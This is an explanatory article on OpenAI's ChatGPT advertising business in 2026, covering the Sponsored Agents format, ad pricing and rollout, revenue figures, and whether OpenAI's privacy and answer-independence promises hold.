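# OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, AI advertising tools and ad tracker

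## The September 2026 announcement and ChatGPT's advertising business

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced a new ad format for ChatGPT and AI tools for advertisers. OpenAI had been selling ads in ChatGPT since February 2026 under the name ChatGPT Ads. The new format, called the Sponsored Agent, is an AI agent that an advertiser pays for and that users can choose to talk to after clicking an ad.

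OpenAI's announcement, *Reimagining advertising with AI*, described Sponsored Agents as a test, and CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reported that only selected US advertisers took part. Advertisers also got a plugin that creates, changes and analyzes campaigns from typed instructions. Ads Manager, the website where they create, pay for and review campaigns, gained tools that suggest wording and pictures based on the advertiser's landing page, the page that opens when someone clicks the ad. An optional feature adapts an ad's existing text to the conversation and translates it into the user's preferred language. HubSpot became OpenAI's first partner in customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep records of customers and possible customers. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, became the first ecommerce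 partner, with an app due to become available internationally from 23 September wherever ChatGPT Ads was on sale.

At least part of the HubSpot integration predates the September announcement by two months. Orange Marketing's *HubSpot Updates* (2026), a marketing agency's recap for the week of 13 July, reported that HubSpot customers could already connect a ChatGPT Ads account, create campaigns and view reports.

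### What an ordinary ad looks like

A ChatGPT ad normally appears below the chatbot's answer. An illustration in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) shows tips for planning a potluck and, under them, a grocer's sponsored listing for an enchilada kit, with its price and cooking time. Digiday's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a visual upgrade* reports that until May 2026 every ad consisted of a headline, a short description, an image and a link. OpenAI then began testing a larger image and a button with words such as "shop now" or "book now". By October, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, OpenAI's advertising system was also writing its own short introduction to explain how the ad relates to the discussion.

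Users see one ad unit at a time, though a unit can hold several images. OpenAI is also testing a format that shows several images from one advertiser while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate a picture. The ad images disappear when the picture is ready. A menu on each ad lets the user hide it, report it or find out why it appeared. The menu also has an "Ask ChatGPT" option because, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the chatbot cannot by default see the ads shown to the user.

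OpenAI has promised since the first test that ads will carry a clear label, but the label has become less prominent. AdExchanger's October article *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes a change from a shaded box with "sponsored" clearly visible at the top to a version with no box and the label off to one side. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that "people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad".

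Advertisers can pay for impressions (each showing of an ad) or for clicks. CPM is the price per thousand impressions (the M stands for *mille*, Latin for thousand), and CPC is the price per click. PPC Land put the price in the February test at $60 per thousand impressions. For campaigns that pay by the click, OpenAI suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. At $60, a thousand impressions cost the same as 20 clicks at $3 or 12 clicks at $5. If an ad gets fewer clicks than that, paying by the click costs less.

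Advertisers usually want a conversion, meaning a purchase, a sign-up or some other action on their own site. To learn whether an ad led to one, advertising companies often rely on cookies, small pieces of information that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Cookies also have other uses, such as keeping people logged in. Within days of the September announcement, an independent researcher reported that OpenAI sets a cookie during ChatGPT use that can be sent back to the company from advertisers' websites. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI's new ad tracker may know what you do after you leave* brought the finding to a wider audience.

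### Who sees ads, and how to avoid them

Ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans have none. The first test covered only logged-in adults. OpenAI now also describes ads for people who use ChatGPT without logging in, and says it keeps those ads suitable for all audiences.

OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it has identified as belonging to people under 18. It identifies them using the age information on the account and, where available, a model that predicts age from signals such as how long the account has existed, the usual hours of use and the general topics discussed. A teenager who gives a false age, and whose age the model also misjudges, would see ads as an adult would.

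OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, and out of Temporary Chats, in which ChatGPT neither uses nor updates its memory of the user. It does not place ads in Dots, its always-on assistant that can shop for users, although a spokesperson quoted in Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* on 2 December left the possibility open.

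Free users can avoid ads by paying for Plus or Pro, or by turning ads off in the settings in exchange for fewer messages a day and the possible loss of features such as image generation and deep research. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, cannot make this trade unless they first drop back to Free. Otherwise, they must move to a more expensive plan to avoid ads. Turning off ad personalization changes which ads appear but does not remove them.

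Fewer than half of eligible users in Britain, the United States and Mexico were seeing ads, according to estimates from the analytics firms Similarweb and Graphite in Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*. The shares were 45.7% in Britain, 43.4% in the United States and 27.8% in Mexico. OpenAI could roughly double its ad audience in its most developed markets without entering new countries.

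### From a US test to 89 countries

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI brought the Go plan to the United States and said that ads would follow. Its announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), set out advertising principles, two of which recur throughout the later debate. Answer independence means that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and conversation privacy means that advertisers cannot read conversations. Two days earlier, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its rival Gemini app (Fortune, 2026).

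The US test began on 9 February. At first it was open only to large advertisers, who had to spend at least $50,000, enough for about 830,000 impressions at $60 per thousand, and could not pay per click. OpenAI dropped both restrictions in May, when it opened a trial version of Ads Manager to US businesses, as Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* reported. Advertisers no longer needed an OpenAI salesperson or an agency to run a campaign.

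Expansion abroad started with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which OpenAI named on 26 March as its next pilots. Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea followed, but published launch dates differ. The Keyword reported that ads were live in Britain by early June, while AdExchanger reported that Brazil joined in August. OpenAI's running post does not give a separate date for each country. On 7 May the company still planned to start in all five "in the coming weeks", and on 11 August it confirmed that ads had launched in all five. All of these accounts would be consistent with a staggered start between those dates.

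The expansion into Europe was larger. On 18 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week, and Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* gives the date as Monday 24 August. European advertisers had to buy through OpenAI's sales team or its partners until 31 August, when OpenAI opened self-service buying across Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa. The latest expansion for which OpenAI has announced a full count brought the total to 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* of 21 October.

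By that day, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since the launch, including those who tried once and left. Alongside that total, AdExchanger cited an estimate from New Street Research, an investment research firm, of about 60,000 active advertisers in early October. Adthena, a company that monitors search advertising, reported much lower counts that also show growth, from 1,082 brands running ChatGPT ads in June to 6,333 in August across the United States, Australia, Britain and the EU. Adthena can presumably count only the ads its own monitoring finds, so its figures are a better guide to growth than to the total number of advertisers.

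### The revenue, and why OpenAI wants it

Nearly every revenue figure for ChatGPT Ads is an annualized run rate, which OpenAI calculates by scaling revenue from a short period up to a full year. These figures measure the pace of revenue at that time, not the total received.

Confusing an annualized rate with revenue already collected appears to have caused one error. Axios, citing Reuters, wrote that the US pilot had collected over $100 million after six weeks. The Keyword and Orange Marketing both give $100 million as an annualized rate, which would mean that OpenAI had collected about $12 million at most. The annualized figure is much more likely to be right. If the company had collected $100 million in six weeks, its annualized rate in March would already have been near $870 million. It would then have barely grown by the end of August, when OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to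 AI* (2026) put the rate at $1 billion, even though the company had entered eight more countries and then most of Europe in those months.

The rate passed $2 billion in November. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that it had reached $3 billion on Cyber Monday (30 November). That figure is one day's revenue, about $8 million, multiplied by 365, and Cyber Monday is one of the best days of the year for selling ads. Gupta quotes Friar's warning in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*: "it is taking a one-day, so I don't want to oversell it". The steadier $2 billion is about 4% of OpenAI's total annualized revenue, which was near $50 billion at the end of November.

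OpenAI's targets were $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios. The 2026 target looks out of reach. Even under the generous assumption that revenue ran at an annual rate of $1 billion from the first day of the test until late August, $2 billion from then until the end of November, and $3 billion throughout December, the year's total would be only about $1.3 billion. Missing the target would not necessarily mean the business is in trouble, since its revenue rate doubled between August and November.

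OpenAI brings in $50 billion a year from other sources, but it also sells ads because most of its users pay nothing and each of them costs money to serve. Running the strongest AI models takes enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Paying subscriptions, including business ones, number just over 100 million, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, a Russian trade-press report that cites Bloomberg. OpenAI says ads pay for keeping the free and cheap plans fast and reliable. Benji Shomair, its vice-president for monetization, argues in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* that the company's mission is to bring advanced AI to everyone and that far more people will use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it, so the mission "actually requires [us] to build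 an ad business".

That argument explains why OpenAI needs some way to pay for free users, but not how much advertising is enough, and the company's finances push toward more. OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, with a listing expected in 2027. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* describes a December memo in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would replace the number of weekly users as their most important business measure. Brockman also said that the free tier would stay and that advertising would help to bring in the money. OpenAI's advertising principles rank user trust and user experience above revenue. The memo and the principles can both hold, since the memo concerns how the company measures itself and the principles concern how it designs ads, but the people who design the ads now work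 under both.

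## What a Sponsored Agent is and how one works

Clicking an ad with a Sponsored Agent opens a chat inside ChatGPT with a chatbot that represents the advertiser, and the user can continue to the advertiser's website from there. An ordinary ChatGPT ad links directly to the advertiser's landing page.

### From the ad to the website

Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) retells OpenAI's example of the format, an ad for a dining table. Suppose a woman is asking ChatGPT how to furnish a small dining room, and the ad appears under one of the answers. She likes the table but doesn't know whether it will fit, how many people it seats or how to care for the finish. With an ordinary ad, she would have to click through to the shop's website and look for the answers there. According to Digiday's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT ad format*, this ad has a button with words such as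 "Chat with us", which opens a chat with the shop's branding inside ChatGPT.

OpenAI says that it labels this chat clearly and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and from the user's existing conversation. According to the company's description, quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, the user can "explain what matters to them", ask the agent further questions and then follow a link in the chat to the advertiser's site.

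So she types that the room is 10 feet long. If the shop's data lists the table as 6 feet long, the agent can work out that centering it leaves 2 feet at each end. It is harder to judge whether that is enough room to pull out a chair and sit down, which she might have asked an assistant in a furniture shop. She asks what red wine does to the finish, makes up her mind and follows the link.

In Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*, OpenAI's Benji Shomair said people typically use the agents to weigh up size, color and price, and then explore related purchases. Someone shopping for a dining table, for example, would probably look at chairs next, which gives the shop a chance at a bigger sale.

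Shomair also said that customers pay on the business's own site, because each business decides how to complete the sale. TuttoAndroid's *OpenAI lancia gli Sponsored Agents* (2026), an Italian news report, gives an example in which an agent discusses a leaking faucet and then books a local technician without the user leaving the chat. The booking goes through Angi, an American company that connects homeowners with tradespeople. But the same article paraphrases Angi's co-founder, Angie Hicks, as saying only that the test takes people from talking about a job to contact with a technician, which could mean a link to Angi's website. Shomair's account is the more direct evidence.

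### Who builds the agent, and what the advertiser pays for

OpenAI builds the chatbot, although Digiday's September report called it "the brand's AI agent". The business supplies instructions and a product feed, which is a file listing its goods with details such as price and size. "We aren't allowing folks to bring their own agents," Shomair said in November. A retailer that has spent years improving its own chatbot therefore has to start again with OpenAI's.

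The brand chooses which sources the agent consults, such as the product feed or a help center, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. Choosing the sources doesn't ensure accurate responses, although the article says it does. Even with good data, the agent has to find the right entry, read it correctly and apply it to a room that the customer has only described. Morgan Brown, director of paid media at Wayfair, a furniture retailer in the test, told Digiday that the company was testing "at limited scale with guardrails around product accuracy, transparency and service handoffs". In a service handoff, a human employee takes over from the chatbot.

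Since November, some businesses have been able to get such an agent without buying an ad. Any business can claim a profile in OpenAI's new Business Hub, get verified and supply details of its products. Online shops and online service companies in the United States can then publish what OpenAI calls a business agent. Users find this free version through ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations. Shomair said that the agent behind the free and paid versions "should be the same".

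So the advertiser buys the ad that brings people to the agent. "Sponsored" describes how the user got there. It is a poor guide to whose interests the agent represents, because the free version represents the seller just as much as the paid one.

### How it differs from other ads and chatbots

Angi has three of these products, which are easy to confuse. The first is an app inside ChatGPT, announced in March (Angi, 2026), which users have to find in the "Apps" menu and connect. It gives advice about repairs and recommends local professionals. When a homeowner clicks a recommendation or asks for a quote, she moves to Angi's own website. There the second product, a chatbot called AI Helper, turns her description of the problem into a request that tradespeople can act on. The third is the Sponsored Agent, which is available to her because Angi bought an ad.

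The table sets the Sponsored Agent beside the things a user might take it for.

| | Who pays | Whose interest it serves | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT ad | The advertiser, per showing or per click | The advertiser's | Nothing itself; OpenAI's ad system uses the conversation to choose it |
| "Ask ChatGPT" option on an ad | OpenAI; the advertiser has paid only for the ad | The user's, under OpenAI's principle of answer independence | The user's conversation with ChatGPT, and the ad she asks about |
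| Sponsored Agent | The advertiser, at a price OpenAI has not announced | The advertiser's | What the user types to it and what the business supplies; OpenAI calls the original chat separate |
| Free business agent | No advertiser; OpenAI offers it free | The business's | What the user types to it and what the business supplies |
| Chatbot on a shop's own website | The shop | The shop's | What the visitor types, and any shop records connected to it |
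| Personal agent, such as OpenAI's Dots | No advertiser, since Dots carries no ads | The user's | Whatever the user gives it access to |

"Ask ChatGPT" is probably the easiest to confuse with a Sponsored Agent, since both let the user ask a chatbot about an ad without leaving the app. If she asks ChatGPT whether the table is good value, it can tell her under OpenAI's principles that a rival's table is cheaper. The Sponsored Agent works from the seller's instructions and material the seller chose. OpenAI has not said whether the agent will compare the table with a competitor's, or what it will do if the table is too big for her room.

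A personal agent acts for the buyer. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the British advertising trade body IPA, describes agents that research, compare, negotiate and sometimes buy on a user's behalf. In the test OpenAI has described, the customer is a person typing her own questions, so Digiday's September report is misleading when it calls the new format "agent-to-agent chat".

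A Sponsored Agent is closest in purpose to a shop's own chatbot, and the main difference is who controls it. A shop that runs its own chatbot can choose the software and keep a full record of what customers ask. With a Sponsored Agent, OpenAI runs the software and holds the transcripts, and the brand receives only the themes of the conversations. Shamsul Chowdhury, who runs paid media at the agency Zeno Group, told Digiday that retailers want to collect customer data through their own sites but know they have to compete for customers wherever those customers are.

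### Forerunners at Meta, Google and Smartly

Farhad Divecha, group chief executive of the agency Accuracast, compared Sponsored Agents to existing ads on Meta's platforms that send people to WhatsApp. Those ads start a conversation with the business, which can then find out who needs a salesperson and who only needs the right page to make a purchase.

Meta's Business Agent automates the business's side of such conversations in WhatsApp and Messenger. More than one million businesses use these agents, according to IPA. Meta also lets companies build custom agents, which OpenAI does not allow. Google's "Business Agent for Leads" resembles the Sponsored Agent even more closely. It puts an agent for the brand, running on Google's Gemini model, inside the ad, so an interested customer can talk to it instead of filling in a form.

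The forerunner with the most direct link to OpenAI comes from Smartly, an advertising technology company. Some of Smartly's clients run ads on Meta's platforms that open a separate window, where a shopping agent tailors product recommendations to the customer. OpenAI partnered with Smartly in spring 2026. The partnership would first help brands adjust their ads in "real time", with chat-based ads as a later aim, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*. Laura Desmond, Smartly's chief executive, said at the time that OpenAI could eventually adopt a format like Smartly's. EMARKETER said the separate window would help preserve users' trust by keeping ads from cluttering ChatGPT's conversations.

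The format OpenAI announced in September has much the same design. It is less clear that Smartly helped build it. Shomair's rule against outside agents seems to exclude Smartly's shopping agent, although Smartly could still help brands with the ads that lead to OpenAI's agents.

Smartly says that the chat format it sells produces five times more sales than Meta's basic ads. EMARKETER, which reported the figure, doesn't say whether it means sales per showing, per click or per dollar spent. Angi says that AI Helper users are three times as likely to request a quote as people who browse its site in the traditional way, and 25% more likely to report that their project was completed successfully.

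Comparisons like Angi's can mislead even when the numbers are correct, because people who chat have often already decided to buy. Suppose 1,000 people click an ad, 50 of them were going to buy anyway, and all 50 are among the 200 who start a chat. Then 25% of the people who chat buy, five times the 5% rate for everyone who clicked, even though the chat produced no extra sales. A fairer test would be to show the same ad to two random groups, with a chat button for one and a website link for the other, and compare total sales.

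### The test so far

OpenAI had hinted at the new format before announcing it. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* said the company would explore "more native" ways for businesses and consumers to interact. On 8 September, eight days before the announcement, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told an investment conference that the existing ads were a "basic starting point" and that the company had yet to launch "a format that feels truly endemic to AI". By the end of the month, Colleen Coulter, who leads OpenAI's global ad solutions, had told an industry audience in New York that Sponsored Agents were the future of AI-native advertising.

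Sponsored Agents were in a limited test. In September OpenAI's Help Center called it an alpha, or early trial, according to TuttoAndroid. OpenAI was not accepting requests for early access and had announced neither a price nor an end date for the pilot. The Help Center also warned advertisers that they might see Sponsored Agents while using ChatGPT even though they could not buy them.

Wayfair confirmed to Digiday that it was taking part, and the Italian site TuttoAndroid reports a statement from Angi about its own test. The site also lists Newegg, Best Buy, Lowe's and VistaPrint, but includes no statements from them, so their participation is less certain. Except for Angi and the printing company VistaPrint, all the named businesses are retailers of physical goods, whose customers often have questions about size, price and compatibility that a product feed can help answer.

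Chowdhury said that for the most part the return on money spent on ChatGPT ads "just hasn't been there". He thought OpenAI could still attract some of the holiday-season budgets of brands facing rising costs and flat returns at Google and Meta if talking to the agent was seamless, which he called "the big 'if'".

OpenAI has since given no figures, but in November Shomair reported "promising results" from early testing, particularly in the depth of the conversations. Shomair also said that a customer who chooses to engage more deeply shows "a high level of intent". Brands have good reason to want to meet these customers. But customers with high intent are also the most likely to have bought without the agent, so long conversations may not prove that it is persuading anyone.

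OpenAI has opened the free business agent to a class of American companies but has so far announced no general release of the paid version. Shomair declined to give a timeline for further rollout. The free agent may still help the ad business, because a company that has already set one up would have less work to do before paying to send people to it.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not said which of its models runs the agents or published the limits on what a business may put in its instructions. For example, a furniture shop could reasonably tell its agent to recommend matching chairs. It might also want to tell the agent not to mention that the finish scratches easily, and no public rule shows whether OpenAI would allow the second instruction.

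The price is also unknown. TuttoAndroid attributes a move toward performance-based pricing to Friar, but it gives no rate and doesn't say which results an advertiser would pay for. How OpenAI charges could affect how the agents behave. OpenAI has little to do after a user clicks an ordinary ad, but every reply from a Sponsored Agent uses computing power. At a flat price of $4 a click, OpenAI would earn the same from a chat of 2 messages as from one of 50, so it would have a reason to keep chats short. If it charged by the message, it would earn more by keeping people talking. If it charged for each sale, it would have a reason to make the agents push harder for sales.

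OpenAI keeps the transcripts but has not said for how long. That could matter in a dispute, because OpenAI has also not said who is responsible for a false claim. Suppose the agent tells the customer that the table can take a hot pan, and the pan ruins the finish. The mistake might come from the shop's product feed or instructions, or OpenAI's model might have misread accurate information. The shop did not choose the model and sees only the themes of its agent's conversations, so it may not find out what the agent said until the customer complains.

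## Is the sponsored conversation separate from ChatGPT's answers?

The woman buying a dining table can ask ChatGPT about it in one chat and the shop's agent in another, without leaving the app. OpenAI calls the two conversations separate, which covers four claims: ads do not change ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI labels the sponsored chat, the sponsored chat is separate from the original one, and advertisers cannot read what people tell ChatGPT. Outsiders can check some of these claims much more easily than others.

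### The five principles

OpenAI's promises go back to the advertising principles that OpenAI published in January, before it had shown any ads:

- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising to support its mission and make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI keeps ads separate and clearly labels them.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations with ChatGPT private from advertisers and never sells them user data.
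- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization, clear the data used for ads, and always have some way to avoid ads.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts user trust and experience above revenue.

The same post previewed the sponsored conversation with an illustration of a traveler who is planning a trip to Santa Fe, sees an ad for desert cottages and can then type questions about them. OpenAI therefore knew such a format was coming when it wrote the principles, yet none of them covers how an advertiser's agent should behave.

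The promise about time spent is the hardest to reconcile with the new format, given Shomair's praise for the depth of the early conversations. A company that treats long conversations as a success has some reason to encourage them, though measuring depth is not the same as designing the agent to prolong a chat.

### Whether ads change ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI says that its ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's responses. The ad system does use the conversation to find a relevant ad. The principle of answer independence allows this because it only forbids ads from influencing answers.

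Recommending the shop's table more often because the shop had started buying ads would be a breach. But a business can also affect ChatGPT's answers without paying. Shomair told reporters in November that signing up for Business Hub should not change how often ChatGPT recommends a company. According to Digiday, he also said the details a company supplies could help ChatGPT mention it in more relevant conversations. If a shop fills in its profile and buys its first ad in the same week, it may start appearing in more answers because of the profile, which makes a real breach harder to spot.

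*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, draws on the writer Alberto Romero to argue that users cannot audit ChatGPT for a subtle bias toward one product. They would need access to OpenAI's training data or its fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a model's behavior. This is true of an individual user, who sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

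A researcher with many accounts could test this better by putting the same question to accounts with and without ads and counting how often a brand comes up. Free users can turn ads off, and OpenAI says that this does not change how ChatGPT answers. Suppose the brand appears in 20% of answers on accounts without ads. If ads raised that to 30%, about 300 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise to 22% with the same chance would take more than 6,000 answers from each group.

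Even a very large test of this kind would miss a bias toward advertisers that OpenAI had trained into the model itself, because both groups of accounts would get the same biased answers. The researcher could instead compare answers from before and after a brand began advertising, but OpenAI updates its models often, and any of those updates might explain a change. An outsider could catch an obvious breach this way but could not rule out a subtle one.

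The promise also covers only ChatGPT's own answers. In the announcement that Schwartz quotes, OpenAI contrasts the sponsored chat with "ChatGPT's independent answers". It does not claim that the agent's replies are independent of the business paying for them.

### Whether OpenAI labels the sponsored chat

This promise is the easiest to test, because anyone who gets one of these ads can check whether the chat is labeled. A missing label would clearly break the promise, but whether a small or faint one did would be a matter of judgment. OpenAI has already replaced the shaded box around ordinary ads with a less prominent label.

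OpenAI's wording has also varied. In September it promised a labeled conversation. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles*, the company said that businesses could use their agent as the destination for an ad, "with sponsored placements labeled". Read literally, the November promise covers only the ad that leads to the chat, though OpenAI may well intend to label both. Labeling only the ad would not be enough, because the free version of the agent also represents the shop.

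### Whether the two chats are really apart

OpenAI describes the sponsored chat as "separate from the original conversation", and it opens as a different chat on the screen. It is less clear whether any information passes between the two.

ChatGPT cannot see ads by default, and OpenAI says that viewing, clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to the chatbot's memory of the user. The company has not said whether these rules cover a conversation with an advertiser's agent. If the user leaves ad personalization on, OpenAI uses her interactions with ads to choose later ones. What she tells the agent might therefore affect which ads she sees next, but OpenAI has not said whether it counts these messages as interactions.

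Users could test for leaks themselves. The woman could tell ChatGPT that there is a green piano in her dining room, then open the sponsored chat and ask the agent what else is in the room. If the agent mentions a green piano, it has received information from her ChatGPT conversation. To test the other direction, she could tell the agent about a parrot and later ask ChatGPT whether she has any pets. Finding no leak would prove less, because a chatbot can receive information without using it.

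If the agent did know about the piano, it would be using a conversation she thought was private to sell to her on the shop's behalf. OpenAI might reply that its own software had read the original chat and that the shop never saw it, but that would be a poor defense.

### What advertisers can read

Conversation privacy limits what advertisers see, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from using conversations to select ads. Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* observed in January that OpenAI could hardly serve relevant ads without access to what people were discussing.

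OpenAI says that advertisers have no access to a user's chats, chat history, memories or personal details, and that they receive only aggregated figures such as total views and clicks. Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, has also told advertisers not to expect reports of the prompts behind their ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. Users cannot verify this, but advertisers can see what they receive. If Ads Manager displayed people's chats, one of the more than 100,000 advertisers that have run campaigns would probably have said so by now, although a private arrangement with one large advertiser would be much harder to detect.

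The promise has an exception for people who "message an advertiser through an ad". In that case, OpenAI says, "the advertiser will only see the messages you send them directly". This means the advertiser can see those messages but not the rest of the user's ChatGPT history.

It is unclear whether this exception covers Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's help page did not use the term in late October, five weeks after the announcement. Most of the exception's wording fits. The user arrives through an ad, and OpenAI's example of asking questions "while making a purchase decision" closely matches its January preview of the format. The phrase "message an advertiser" fits less well, because the user is typing to a chatbot that OpenAI runs, and nobody at the advertiser may read the messages.

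In November OpenAI made a stricter promise about the free version, saying that it does not share Business Agent chats with businesses and gives them aggregated insights only once the number of conversations passes a threshold, according to CNA. Businesses can sponsor these same agents, so the promise most likely covers the paid version too. If so, the shop currently sees less than the exception allows, and giving it a transcript would break the promise even though the help page's wording seems to permit it.

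That arrangement may not last. Shomair told Digiday that conversation themes were the only insight provided "today". Wayfair's mention of "service handoffs" also suggests that a human employee can take over from the agent, and the employee would presumably need to see what the customer had written. Users would be wise to assume that the business can read anything they type to its agent.

### Four hard cases

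Suppose the woman tells the agent that her mother has used a wheelchair since a stroke, and asks whether the wheelchair will fit under the table. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about personal health, but this rule governs where an ad appears, and she has brought up health inside the ad. The help page says that advertisers never receive sensitive information such as health topics, but also that they see the messages a user sends them directly. This probably means that OpenAI won't pass on health details from her ChatGPT conversations, but that she can disclose them herself. Under the November promise, the shop would not get her message, and might at most learn that wheelchair access was a common theme.

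OpenAI has not said whether an agent should discourage such details or avoid using them. To do either, the agent would have to recognize them, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a chatbot can reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. For example, a question about the clearance under a table may reveal a disability. The problem would be greater with an advertiser that sells health services, since its customers could hardly ask a useful question without disclosing something sensitive. OpenAI allows some health and financial companies to advertise if they meet strict criteria, though none of them is among the companies named in the Sponsored Agents test.

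Suppose she asks the agent whether a rival's table is better. The business chooses the agent's sources, and few shops would supply a competitor's catalog. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is adding verified 'Business Agents' to help you shop more effectively* reports that OpenAI recommends the agents for comparing products from the same provider. The agent might decline, praise its sponsor, or answer from what the underlying model learned in training, which could be out of date. None of these replies would breach answer independence, because they are not ChatGPT's. A false statement about the rival would be a misleading ad, which she could report to OpenAI if she recognized it as false. She would do better to ask ChatGPT for the comparison.

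She might also go back to ChatGPT and ask whether the agent was right about the finish. ChatGPT probably cannot see what the agent told her. The "Ask ChatGPT" option shares the ad, but OpenAI has not said that it also shares the sponsored chat, so she may have to paste in or describe the agent's reply. She then brings the seller's claims into her ChatGPT conversation herself, and ChatGPT may refer back to them in later chats if she has that setting on. This breaks no promise as long as ChatGPT judges the claims as strictly as it would if the shop were not an advertiser.

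However, ChatGPT's agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the shop can use Business Hub to supply product details to both ChatGPT and its own agent. If both chatbots tell her that the finish resists heat, they may be repeating the same product feed. She should ask ChatGPT where the claim comes from and look for a review or test that the shop did not write.

In the last case, she asks nothing unusual. She sees a label at the top of the sponsored chat, exchanges 30 messages with the agent, and goes to make dinner. When she picks up her phone again, the screen shows only the last few replies. If the label has scrolled out of sight, she may forget whose agent she is talking to, even though OpenAI labeled the conversation. OpenAI has not said whether the label stays in view, and experiments on whether people notice chatbot advertising give reason to think this matters. Fixing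 the label to the top of the screen would solve most of the problem and take very little work.

### Will the need for revenue wear the separation down?

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February, the day the ad test began. She explained why in a *New York Times* essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Hitzig does not object to advertising as such, since AI models are expensive to run. Her concern is what the advertising may become. Put as a chain of premises, with some links filled in from other reporting, the argument runs like this:

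1. People have told ChatGPT deeply personal things, which advertising could use to manipulate them.
2. OpenAI needs far more advertising revenue than it has.
3. Weakening the separation between ads and conversations would bring in more.
4. Nobody outside the company can reliably stop it from weakening its own rules.
5. OpenAI will therefore probably weaken them over time.

People almost certainly confide in ChatGPT. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, Hitzig says users have shared things including medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and she refers to an "archive of human candor". OpenAI is also under pressure to increase revenue. Its goal of $100 billion from ads in 2030, which Axios reported, is 50 times the annualized rate it reached in November, and The Decoder expects a stock market listing to add to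 the pressure.

The claim that weaker separation would make OpenAI more money is more doubtful. Ads bring in about 4% of its revenue, and much of the rest comes from people and businesses who pay because they find the answers useful. If users learned that advertisers could buy a recommendation, OpenAI could lose more in subscriptions than it earns from ads. But the risk of losing subscribers protects users mainly against a sudden, scandalous breach. A slightly fainter label or a slightly pushier agent would drive few people away, and a company could make many such changes without deciding to abandon its principles.

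Some outsiders can also intervene. Regulators can punish a company that breaks its public promises, though they may do so late. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* recalls that Facebook settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011. A quiz app later harvested data on up to 87 million people, which ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and the commission's $5 billion penalty followed only in 2019. Hitzig wants independent bodies with real power over how companies use this data. She also proposes data cooperatives and using revenue from business customers to subsidize everyone else. *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* (Vicioso, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has instead pledged to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads and ran Super Bowl commercials about the harm ads could do in personal conversations.

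OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads "a last resort" in May 2024, according to Hindustan Times, and the company announced them 20 months later. That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks that OpenAI might abandon its advertising principles, because Altman hadn't promised never to run ads. OpenAI has promised to keep the principles, saying it "will always remain true" that answers stay independent and conversations stay private, so a retreat would be much harder to explain away.

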